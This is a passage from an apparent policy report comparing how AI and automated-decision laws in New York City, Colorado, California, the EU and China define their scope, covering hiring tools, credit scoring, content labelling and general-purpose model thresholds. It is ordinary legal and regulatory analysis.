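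In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools never reached the department. The department relies on complaints and has promised to route them properly.

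The Comptroller's comparison covers employers who had disclosed an audit. Better checking would catch their mistakes but do little about employers who decided that their tool did not meet the "substantially assist" test, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Hilke Schellmann, who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, an association of personnel managers. That is a slight overstatement, since one employer told the Cornell researchers that the law had led it to stop using such tools for its New York jobs.

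### Colorado: "substantial factor", then "materially influence"

Colorado's legislature set a much lower threshold in 2024. Its act covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision and it was capable of altering the outcome. An employer could not avoid the act by adding a human reviewer, since a score can alter the outcome even if a person makes the final decision.

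Colorado's act never took effect. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed it as too broad, and state leaders began to reconsider it. In August 2025 the legislature held a special session and postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block the act, arguing that its duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. The attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so no company ever had to apply the "substantial factor" test.

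Colorado's new statute covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. In the news site Particle News's summary of the central definition, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor that ranks, scores, recommends or otherwise shapes the choice. The law blog Byte Back (2026) describes this as narrower than the old test. On the wording Particle News gives, the difference looks small, because a score that can change who gets a job is hardly trivial.

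The new statute is narrower in other, clearer ways. Byte Back notes that it applies only to technology that processes personal data, and not to systems that use only anonymised or publicly available information. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments or run risk-management programmes. The new wording is wider in one respect, because it applies to anything that "uses computation", whereas the 2024 act applied to AI systems, defined much as in the EU. It therefore no longer matters whether a regression counts as inference.

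### California: "facilitate" becomes "replace"

California's privacy statute required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making but did not define the term. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined it to cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to execute a decision, replace human decision-making, or "substantially facilitate" it. To "substantially facilitate" meant using the output as "a key factor" in a person's decision. The agency's example was a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor.

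The draft also gave an unusually clear answer to the old complaint that such definitions cover spreadsheets, which was that coverage depends on how the spreadsheet is used. A spreadsheet would count if a company used it to run a regression on its best managers, find out what they have in common and promote the junior staff who share those traits. It would not count if a manager used it to add up the marks that colleagues had given each employee, because it would then only organise human judgements.

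The state chamber of commerce complained in a comment on the draft (CalChamber, 2025) that the rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", and the rules became final in September. They apply to technology that handles people's personal data and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

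Under the legal definition of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the change limits the rules "at this time" to a higher-risk use, decisions with no human involvement. The agency wanted to make the rules simpler to follow and closer to those of other jurisdictions, and it may revisit the definition. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of "significant decisions" covered by the rules and stated that advertising is not one. Spreadsheets and calculators remain exempt as long as they do not replace human decision-making, but the agency deleted the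 two worked examples.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence". One commenter feared that companies would then claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed because the rules cover any technology that uses computation to reach a decision. It was surely right, since that wording applies whatever technique a system uses.

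California's exemption is harder to abuse than New York's because it depends on what the reviewer does, while New York's depends on the weight an employer assigns to the score. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections an hour cannot be analysing them, so California's rules cover an employer who relies on that recruiter. This is hard to prove, however, because the evidence is in the employer's own records and a rejected applicant sees only the rejection.

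### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

On its face, the European Union's rule is the narrowest. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually demand that a human look at the case.

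SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay and sells this score to banks and other firms. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase data she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the banks made decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank was treated as making a decision, because the bank cannot explain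 a score it did not calculate, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty under Article 22 to do so.

The Court could give effect to the word "solely" because it treated the scoring itself as the decision. No person takes part when SCHUFA's computers produce the score, so that step is fully automated even if a loan officer signs the letter afterwards. Whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score is still a matter of degree, and the Court gave no percentage, but a court can check how often a low score led to anything other than a refusal.

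The judgment also weakens one justification for California's final text. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the new exemption brings the state closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions. That is true of Article 22's wording, but as the Court reads it, the article can also cover a score that a person goes on to use.

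### One hiring tool, four tests

Suppose an employer with offices in New York, Denver, Los Angeles and Berlin buys a program that gives applicants a score from 0 to 100. The vendor used machine learning to compare the CVs of past applicants with the employer's decisions on them. The employer could use the score in several ways without changing the software.

| How the office uses the score | New York City | Colorado from 2027 | California | EU after SCHUFA |
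|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects everyone below 70, and nobody looks | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| A recruiter clicks "confirm" and departs from the score in 2 cases out of 100; written policy gives the score the same weight as experience and education | Outside on paper | Inside | Inside, because the recruiter analyses nothing | Probably inside |
| A trained recruiter reads every file, often departs from the score and can explain why; same written policy | Outside | Probably inside | Outside | Probably outside |

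Colorado's 2024 act would have covered all three offices, because the score could alter the outcome in each. The laws diverge most in the middle row. New York's department could argue that this employer relies "solely" on the score in practice, but it would need evidence from inside the office to overcome the written policy. A German court could look at the 98 cases out of 100 in which the recruiter followed the program.

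The Berlin office's case differs from SCHUFA's because a vendor of hiring software usually works on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account. The duties under Article 22 would then probably fall on the employer, who would be answerable for the scoring as well as the rejection.

When an employer uses a tool can matter as much as how strongly the tool influences the decision. If the employer used the program only to find people in a CV database and invite them to apply, New York's law would not apply, even in the first row.

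### How much influence should count

Businesses have a reasonable case for a high threshold. Nearly every office decision now involves software that sorts, filters or totals something. A law that covers any "basis" for a decision makes a company examine all of that software, including tools that barely affect the decision. The trade groups that opposed Colorado's act stressed the cost to small developers and the difficulty of knowing what the law required.

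A high bar for coverage may also improve behaviour. An employer who can avoid an audit by having a competent person read every file has a reason to hire one. Under a law like Colorado's 2024 act, doing so would not exempt the employer. *Null Compliance* concedes that New York's exemption may encourage employers to rely less on their tools. Applicants may not benefit, however. The study points out that employers do not have to disclose how biased their human reviewers are, so an applicant assessed by a person instead of the program may fare worse.

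Advocates of broad wording reply that the applicant faces the same program in every office. *Null Compliance* objects that the law could protect a job seeker at one employer but not at another that uses the same tool, because the two describe their internal procedures differently. It proposes tying the law to the tool's purpose, so that the law would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how it was built or how much weight the employer claims to give it. A regulator could then identify covered tools from vendors' catalogues.

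The incentive argument holds only if the law provides a way to check that the review is real. California's conditions at least describe a real reviewer, while New York's rules do not mention one. For hiring, the purpose test seems the better choice because applicants almost never learn how a score affected them. Careful employers would have to pay for audits too, but that is easier to accept if the law requires an annual test rather than a full risk-management programme.

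### The 2025 moratorium

Broad wording reduces regulators' reach when it appears in a law that blocks other laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The bill used the 2020 federal definition of AI, and defined an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

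Cavello and colleagues group this definition with that of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Most of its wording matches New York's Local Law 144 almost exactly, but it uses "materially influence" instead of "substantially assist", and there is no city department to interpret it narrowly. The drafters used language written to protect job applicants to define which protections would lapse.

The third category would have blocked much more state law than a ban limited to AI. If Congress had barred states only from regulating AI, a state whose tenant-screening law covered both machine-learning scores and a points table that an analyst worked out from old records could still have enforced it against the points table. The House text covered both, since the table derives from "data analytics" and influences the landlord. Other laws that never mention AI were also at risk. Colorado has restricted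 insurers' use of outside consumer data and predictive models since 2021, and San Francisco banned certain rent-setting software in 2024. Such software typically recommends a rent that a landlord is free to reject, so it might have fallen outside a moratorium limited to tools that fully replace human decisions, but the House text also covered tools that "materially influence" them.

The House text exempted laws of general application that treat comparable systems alike. This would have protected ordinary discrimination law, but not rules aimed specifically at automated tools, including Local Law 144, California's privacy rules and both of Colorado's acts. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

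## "Recommendation", "deep synthesis" and "generative AI": the Chinese sequence

Chinese regulators have mostly defined AI by what an online service does for its users, such as choosing their news or answering their questions. The three main rules are the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, the provisions on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, and the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led the drafting of all three and left the older rules in force each time, so a company that runs a chatbot may have duties under all of them.

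### Five types of algorithm

The recommendation provisions cover anyone who uses algorithmic recommendation technology to provide "internet information services" in mainland China. Article 2, as it reads in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from a project at Stanford University, lists five types of algorithm:

- generative or synthetic, which produce content;
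- personalised recommendation, as in a short-video feed;
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics;
- search filtering;
- dispatching and decision-making, as when a delivery platform assigns orders.

The drafters used their existing term, "recommendation", to cover both video feeds and programs that assign orders to couriers, although the latter do not recommend anything. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, traces this combination to separate complaints. Communist Party officials disliked the news app Toutiao because its algorithm threatened their control over which stories people read. In 2020, a magazine article described how delivery platforms' algorithms exploited riders and put them in danger, and within a year the public outcry had led to new provisions for workers. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch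 workers to protect their pay and rest.

The provisions never mention artificial intelligence, and they do not require an algorithm to learn or infer anything. They cover both a platform that assigns orders with a hand-written formula based on distance and one that uses a neural network. The EU's dispute over whether its definition of AI includes regression therefore cannot arise here.

The rules apply only if the company uses the algorithm "to provide information to users". A program that schedules warehouse robots may use the same mathematics as courier dispatch, but it provides no information to users, so the rules don't cover it. The list of algorithm types may also be open-ended. It ends with 等, which can mean "and so on" or simply mark the end of a list, and DigiChina's translators chose the open-ended reading.

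A Chinese rule therefore covered text generation before ChatGPT existed. The law firm Han Kun (2023) told clients in February of that year that tools like ChatGPT fell mainly under the generative or synthetic type, and that companies planning to offer them would have to follow the recommendation provisions. But those provisions contain little that suits a chatbot. They forbid synthetic fake news and require platforms to label unmarked synthetic content before spreading it. Many of the other duties concern feeds, such as letting users switch off recommendations or delete the tags a platform has assigned to them.

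### Deep synthesis

The CAC and two ministries issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022. Article 23, as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), part of a database of AI laws, defines the technology as the use of algorithms "to create text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes, or other information". It gives deep learning and virtual reality as examples and then names six kinds of generating or editing, without limiting the definition to them:

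- text, including style conversion and "question-and-answer dialogues";
- voices, including text-to-speech;
- other sound, such as music;
- faces, gestures and other biometric features in images and video;
- everything else in images and video, including "image generation, enhancement, or restoration";
- digital characters and virtual scenes.

The original concern was deepfakes, particularly the face-swapping videos that had caught the public's attention. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term, and regulators adopted it. The new term is also broader. A deepfake involves deception about a person or an event, but deep synthesis includes programs that involve no deception, such as one that restores a scratched family photograph.

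The Chinese text of the deep synthesis provisions describes the algorithms as 生成合成类, the same phrase the recommendation provisions use for their generative or synthetic type. Lawyers at first wondered whether "deep synthesis" and "generative or synthetic type" meant different things. The CAC settled the question in practice by offering a single option on its online filing form, "generative or synthetic type (deep synthesis)", as Han Kun noted in August 2023.

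In the January 2022 draft, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), the item on the non-biometric parts of images covered only editing. The final text added image generation, probably because several companies had released programs in the intervening months that generate pictures from written descriptions, though the general wording of the definition already covered images. The draft also required every provider to file with the CAC, but the final text limited that duty to services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people.

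The duties reflect concern about fakes. A provider must verify users' real identities, put an unobtrusive mark on everything its service produces, and add a conspicuous label where the output might mislead the public. If the service edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned. App stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed their filings.

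### Why the CAC wrote another rule

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC issued the deep synthesis provisions. The provisions' definition already covered ChatGPT, since the text had included "question-and-answer dialogues" since the January draft. Even so, by April 2023 the CAC had published a draft of a new rule for what Sheehan describes as almost exactly the same set of applications.

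The difficulty lay in the duties that the definition triggered. A label warns viewers that a video is not real, but it does much less about a chatbot's false answers, because users already know the chatbot is a machine. The deep synthesis provisions also limit "training data" to "annotated or benchmark datasets". Large language models learn mostly from unannotated web text, so on a literal reading the duties on training data missed most of what the models learned from. The generative AI measures expressly cover "pre-training" and require lawful sources for it.

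The generative AI measures also changed who is responsible for content. The deep synthesis provisions give providers duties much like those of a social media platform, which reviews what its users make and removes what is illegal. Article 9 of the generative AI measures makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content".

Sheehan also points out that the deep synthesis provisions apply only to services provided through the internet, so they don't cover generative programs that run offline. This gap seemed minor in 2023 but matters more now that phones can run models themselves. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative services on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, according to the state broadcaster's report *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (张, 2026).

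As usual, the CAC left the old rule as it was. Sheehan explains that Chinese regulators regard the resulting confusion for companies as an acceptable drawback. The method is quick. The CAC published its draft in April 2023, and the final measures were in force by mid-August. The EU needed more than two years to replace the Commission's 2021 definition of AI, although it was writing legislation and the CAC was writing a departmental rule. But each new Chinese definition overlaps with the old ones, so a company's lawyer has to check a product against all of them.

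### From the April draft to the final measures

The final text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the draft is in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generates content "based on algorithms, models, or rules" | "Models and relevant technologies that have the ability to generate content" |
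| Content named | Text, images, audio, video, code | Text, images, audio, video |
| Activities | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the public |
| Who must file | Every provider of a public service | Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
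| Training data | Provider must ensure its truth and accuracy | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Unlawful output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must stop it, correct the model and report it |

The word "rules" in the draft would have covered very simple software, such as a program that writes "Rain in Chengdu tomorrow, high of 14" by filling gaps in a template according to rules a person wrote. The final definition requires a model or a "relevant" technology, so this program is probably outside it, though nobody has said what "relevant" covers. Deleting "rules" resembles the EU's exclusion of systems that run only on human-written rules, but the CAC did not have to explain what inference is. Removing "code" from the list changed little, because the list gives only examples and an assistant that writes programs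 still generates content.

The draft was ambiguous about research. In DigiChina's translation, it covers the research and development of generative products as well as services to the public, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that it covers research and development only when they lead to a public service. Article 2 of the final version settles this by exempting organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The final version also applies to foreign services offered there, and Article 20 lets the CAC arrange to have them blocked.

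Companies pressed for the changes. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two texts for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk among those that gave feedback, along with research institutes attached to government bodies such as the industry ministry. Sun and Zeng infer influence from public statements and from what later changed, so their evidence is circumstantial, and they say only that the input "appear[s]" to have mattered. The list of signatories also suggests industry influence. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text, including the science ministry and the economic planning commission, which are supposed to help the industry grow. The final text has new articles encouraging innovation in chips, algorithms and data.

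The narrowing was smaller than the table suggests, because the older rules still apply. The final measures dropped the draft's requirement that providers collect users' real identities. But a chatbot is also a deep synthesis service, and the deep synthesis provisions still require identity checks. The final measures also removed the draft's fines, but under the recommendation provisions, a company that refuses to make a required algorithm filing still faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Sun and Zeng add that neither of the older rules is limited to services offered to "the public".

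### "Public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization"

A company that meets one of the three definitions is subject to the general duties. Two of the heaviest duties, filing with the CAC and a security assessment, apply under all three rules only if the service also has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

The phrase comes from 2018 rules on online services, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Article 2 lists services including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, "information sharing" and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). It then adds any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The rules set no minimum number of users, although marked growth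 in users can require a new assessment.

The drafters of 2018 had in mind services where strangers talk to each other and might organise. A chatbot is a poor fit, because each user talks to it alone and cannot publish anything to the others. It might count as "information sharing", a phrase loose enough to cover most of the internet. A better argument for including chatbots is that a single model answering millions of people can affect public opinion by giving them all the same slant on a political question.

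A company that meets the condition must submit its security assessment before launch. Under the recommendation provisions, it then has ten working days after launch to file its algorithm. The filing includes the company's name, the form of the service, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. Generative services have a separate procedure, in which the provincial internet office passes the application to the national office.

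Local officials appear to treat the public-opinion condition as nearly always met. In its guide to the filing procedures, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government tells companies that anyone who uses algorithmic recommendation technology to provide online information services to users must file. A reviewer's comment still visible in the document quotes Article 24 of the provisions, which limits the duty to services that meet the condition.

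Companies unsure whether they must file have good reason to do so anyway. App stores may refuse to list a deep synthesis app that has no filing, and a company is unlikely to win a dispute with the CAC over the meaning of "social mobilization". Sun and Zeng thought that some of the first companies to file generative services may have done so voluntarily, to reduce later risk.

### What the filing lists show

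According to Han Kun, companies had filed 223 algorithms under the recommendation provisions by January 2023, with as many as 13 from a single company. Sheehan reports that some companies had to complete more than five filings for the same app, each for a different algorithm.

The first deep synthesis list, in June 2023, had 41 entries. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) mentions Baidu's PLATO language model, a video generator from the short-video platform Kuaishou and a face-swapping function in the app Doupai. All three fit the aims of the rule. The list also includes the customer-service algorithm of Meituan, a platform best known for food delivery. Customer service has very little to do with public opinion, so either the CAC interprets the public-opinion condition broadly or Meituan registered as a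 precaution.

The lists then grew quickly. In August 2024 the CAC published 487 more deep synthesis algorithms in one batch, including some from foreign firms such as the computer maker HP, as Feng reported in *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. The word "deepfake" in that headline comes from the rule's origins, but a list that long, with a PC maker on it, must consist largely of ordinary features that generate text, speech or images.

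Generative services have their own list. Sun and Zeng counted eleven companies with completed filings in early September 2023, three weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of March 2025 the list had 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one companion service.

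Another 955 applications had completed "registration", a lighter procedure that local offices handle for companies connecting their product to a model that somebody else has already filed. In September and October 2026 registrations outnumbered filings by 224 to 133, so the CAC is now adding more businesses that use other companies' models than businesses with their own. This is possible because the definition of a provider covers anyone who uses the technology to provide a generative service, including through a programming interface. Both the company that sells access to a model and the company that builds an app on it can therefore be providers.

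Adding the lists together would give a meaningless total, because deep synthesis entries are algorithms, generative entries are services, and one chatbot can appear on both lists. The lists also don't show how many companies ignore the rules, since a missing entry is as ambiguous as a missing hiring audit in New York.

Since 9 November 2026, companies have been able to use a single website for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). They no longer have to work out which portal to use, but they still have to work out which definitions their product meets, because the duties differ.

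### Four hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to hypothetical services offered to the public in China. It omits the public-opinion condition, which determines only whether filing and a security assessment are required.

| Service | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions | Generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's program that assigns orders to couriers | Inside | Outside | Outside |
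| A neural network that sharpens blurred photographs | Inside | Inside | Arguable |
| A customer-service bot that writes its own answers | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| A customer-service bot that picks from stored answers | Probably inside, as search filtering | Outside | Outside |
| A language model that only sorts complaints into categories | Depends on what the sorting affects | Probably outside | Probably outside |

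Article 20, on platforms that dispatch workers, would make little sense unless a courier counted as a "user" to whom the platform provides information. The text gives a platform a decent argument against filing its dispatch algorithm, because an instruction to collect an order from a restaurant does not shape opinion. It might mobilise people in the literal sense, but the 2018 drafters plainly had protests in mind.

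**Photo enhancement.** A slider that brightens a picture by multiplying every pixel value by the same number is not deep synthesis. A neural network that sharpens a blurred face fills in plausible detail that the camera never recorded, and may slightly change the person's face. The deep synthesis definition explicitly includes enhancement, so the service must mark the file. The file needs a conspicuous label only if the change is significant and might mislead the public. Whether the generative AI measures also apply depends on whether sharpening a user's own picture is a service "for the generation of" images. This makes little difference to marking, because the measures refer back to the deep synthesis provisions on that point.

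Suppose the hardware shop in the earlier invented example opens a branch in Shanghai, with a customer service chatbot built on a filed language model. All three definitions cover the chatbot. By the letter of the 2018 rules, a bot that discusses refunds on drills has no public opinion properties, so the shop would not need to register. But Meituan's bot was on the first list, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise registering anyway. If the shop replaced the chatbot with a menu of stored answers, the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures would no longer apply, even if the stored answers were wrong.

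A company might use a language model only to classify customer complaints as "refund", "delivery" or "other". The model still meets the definition in Article 22 of the generative AI measures, which covers technology with the "ability to generate content". Article 2, however, applies the measures to services that generate content for the public. The customers receive no generated content, so the better reading is that the measures do not cover the service. If the company lets the model add a sentence explaining the tag to the customer, it is generating text for the public and the measures apply.

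Whether the recommendation provisions apply depends on how the tags are used. If a complaints department uses them only to assign complaints to employees, no user receives information based on them, and the company does not have to file the algorithm. If a forum uses the same model to tag posts and then hides or promotes them, that is filtering or ranking. Forums are the first item on the 2018 list, so the operator has to file the algorithm.

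### The 2025 labelling measures

In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September that year. The measures apply to online service providers already covered by the recommendation provisions, the deep synthesis provisions or the generative AI measures, rather than relying on a new definition of AI. They keep the exemption for organisations that do not serve the public. The content covered is text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information generated or synthesised with AI. The Chinese term for it, 生成合成内容, combines the earlier rules' words for generation and synthesis.

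Labels can be explicit or implicit. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text at the start of an article or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Explicit labels are compulsory for the services that the deep synthesis provisions list as likely to mislead, including chatbots that imitate people and face-swapping programs. The sharpened photograph would normally carry only an implicit label.

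The measures also reach companies that generate nothing. A platform that lets people publish content must check the file for an implicit label and act on what it finds:

- if the label is there, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated;
- if there is no label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform describes it as possibly so;
- if there is neither, but the platform detects traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected.

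The last step is weak because a screenshot of a labelled image lacks the original's metadata, so a user can easily hide the image's origin. The platform then depends on detection software, which will miss some synthetic images and label some real ones "suspected". Users can also ask a provider for a copy without an explicit label. The provider may agree if its contract makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months.

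### "Synthetic content" in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act does not define generative AI. Article 50, on transparency, instead describes what the system produces. Providers of AI systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. The Act does not define "synthetic" either. The marking duty began to apply in August 2026, although an amending regulation that July gave systems already on the market a few extra months.

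The main difference from China is that the EU's duty exempts tools that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input. The photo sharpener would usually qualify, while in China its output needs an implicit label. A tool that replaces the sky in a holiday picture is harder to classify, because many photographers would now call that standard editing. The marking duty also applies only to an "AI system", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a program that may not infer. That is seldom a problem in practice, since almost every program that produces convincing pictures or speech has learned from data.

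Article 50 requires anyone who professionally uses a system to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. Chinese regulators started with a similar concern before their term widened. The EU definition excludes text. Publishers must disclose AI-written text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Human sign-off also complicates laws on automated decisions.

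A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The duty applies whether or not the chatbot generates content, so it covers a bot that chooses among stored answers if the bot uses machine learning to understand the question. The Chinese definitions of deep synthesis and generative AI do not cover such a bot.

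California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 with duties that began in August 2026, does define generative AI. The term means a system that can generate "derived synthetic content" that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". Like the Chinese measures, this definition depends on what a system can do. But it excludes programs that have no training data, such as a template that writes weather reports, and it has no vague phrase like "relevant technologies" under which they might still be covered.

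The act also has a size condition, which the Chinese and EU rules lack. It applies only to a company whose system is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. An image generator with 900,000 users has no duties under the act but would have to mark its images in China and the EU. The threshold spares small firms the cost of providing the free detection tool that the act requires, and it concentrates enforcement on a few large companies. It also means that someone who wants to make an unmarked fake can use a smaller generator that the act doesn't cover.

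The act's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, but its disclosure duties apply only to images, video and audio. Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in this content and offer users a visible one. A company whose chatbot produces only text has nothing to label, even if the chatbot has a hundred million users.

It is also unclear how to count users when one company's model powers many products. A firm might license an image generator to ten apps, each with 300,000 separate monthly users. The act applies if the "system" is the generator, which has three million users, but not if each app is its own system, because each is well below the threshold. The act requires a covered company that licenses its system to make the licensee preserve the disclosure function. This suggests that the legislature regarded a licensed copy as the same system, but the act does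 not specify whose users to count.

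## "General-purpose" and "frontier" models: defining by size and capability

California's million-user threshold is based on how widely a company's product is used. Laws on the most powerful models mostly set thresholds for the computing used to train them, which a developer can estimate before anyone uses the model. The EU, California and New York all have such thresholds, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. In Congress, one bill copies California's computing threshold, and another would ban systems based on what they can do, regardless of size.

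### Why the 2021 draft had no place for ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 draft tied most duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk because its provider sold it for that purpose. The provider knew the use in advance, so it could test the software for it and document the results.

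OpenAI released ChatGPT without any such purpose. A personnel manager could ask it to rank applicants, but OpenAI had not offered it for that, so the draft would probably not have classed it as high-risk. OpenAI's main duty would have been to tell people they were talking to a machine. Any heavier duties would have fallen on the employer, who had never seen the training data and so could not have documented it.

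EU governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT, since companies were already selling access to general text models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the governments' negotiations, proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone gave them a purpose it covered. The governments changed course in their joint position of December 2022, which would have applied adapted versions of the Act's high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk tasks. They adopted this position six days after ChatGPT's release but had drafted it before.

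In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed duties for "foundation models", which it defined by three features: training on broad data, design for general output, and adaptability to many tasks. In the final negotiations France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on such models, partly to protect European developers. The compromise of December 2023 placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the few most capable. The term "foundation model" dropped out of the EU text, but the three features reappeared in American laws.

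### Article 3(63)

The final Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63).

| Words of Article 3(63) | Effect |
|---|---|
| "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | An example, not a requirement. Self-supervision means learning from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word, without human labels |
| "displays significant generality" | The central test |
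| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Explains generality, but sets no number of tasks and no level of competence |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Covers downloads as well as paid access |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Describes a component that other firms build on |
| "except AI models that are used for research, development or prototyping activities" | Applies only before the model goes on the market |

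The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has no size condition, but Recital 98 suggests one by treating models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties.

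Heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations to the class.

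### Counting the operations

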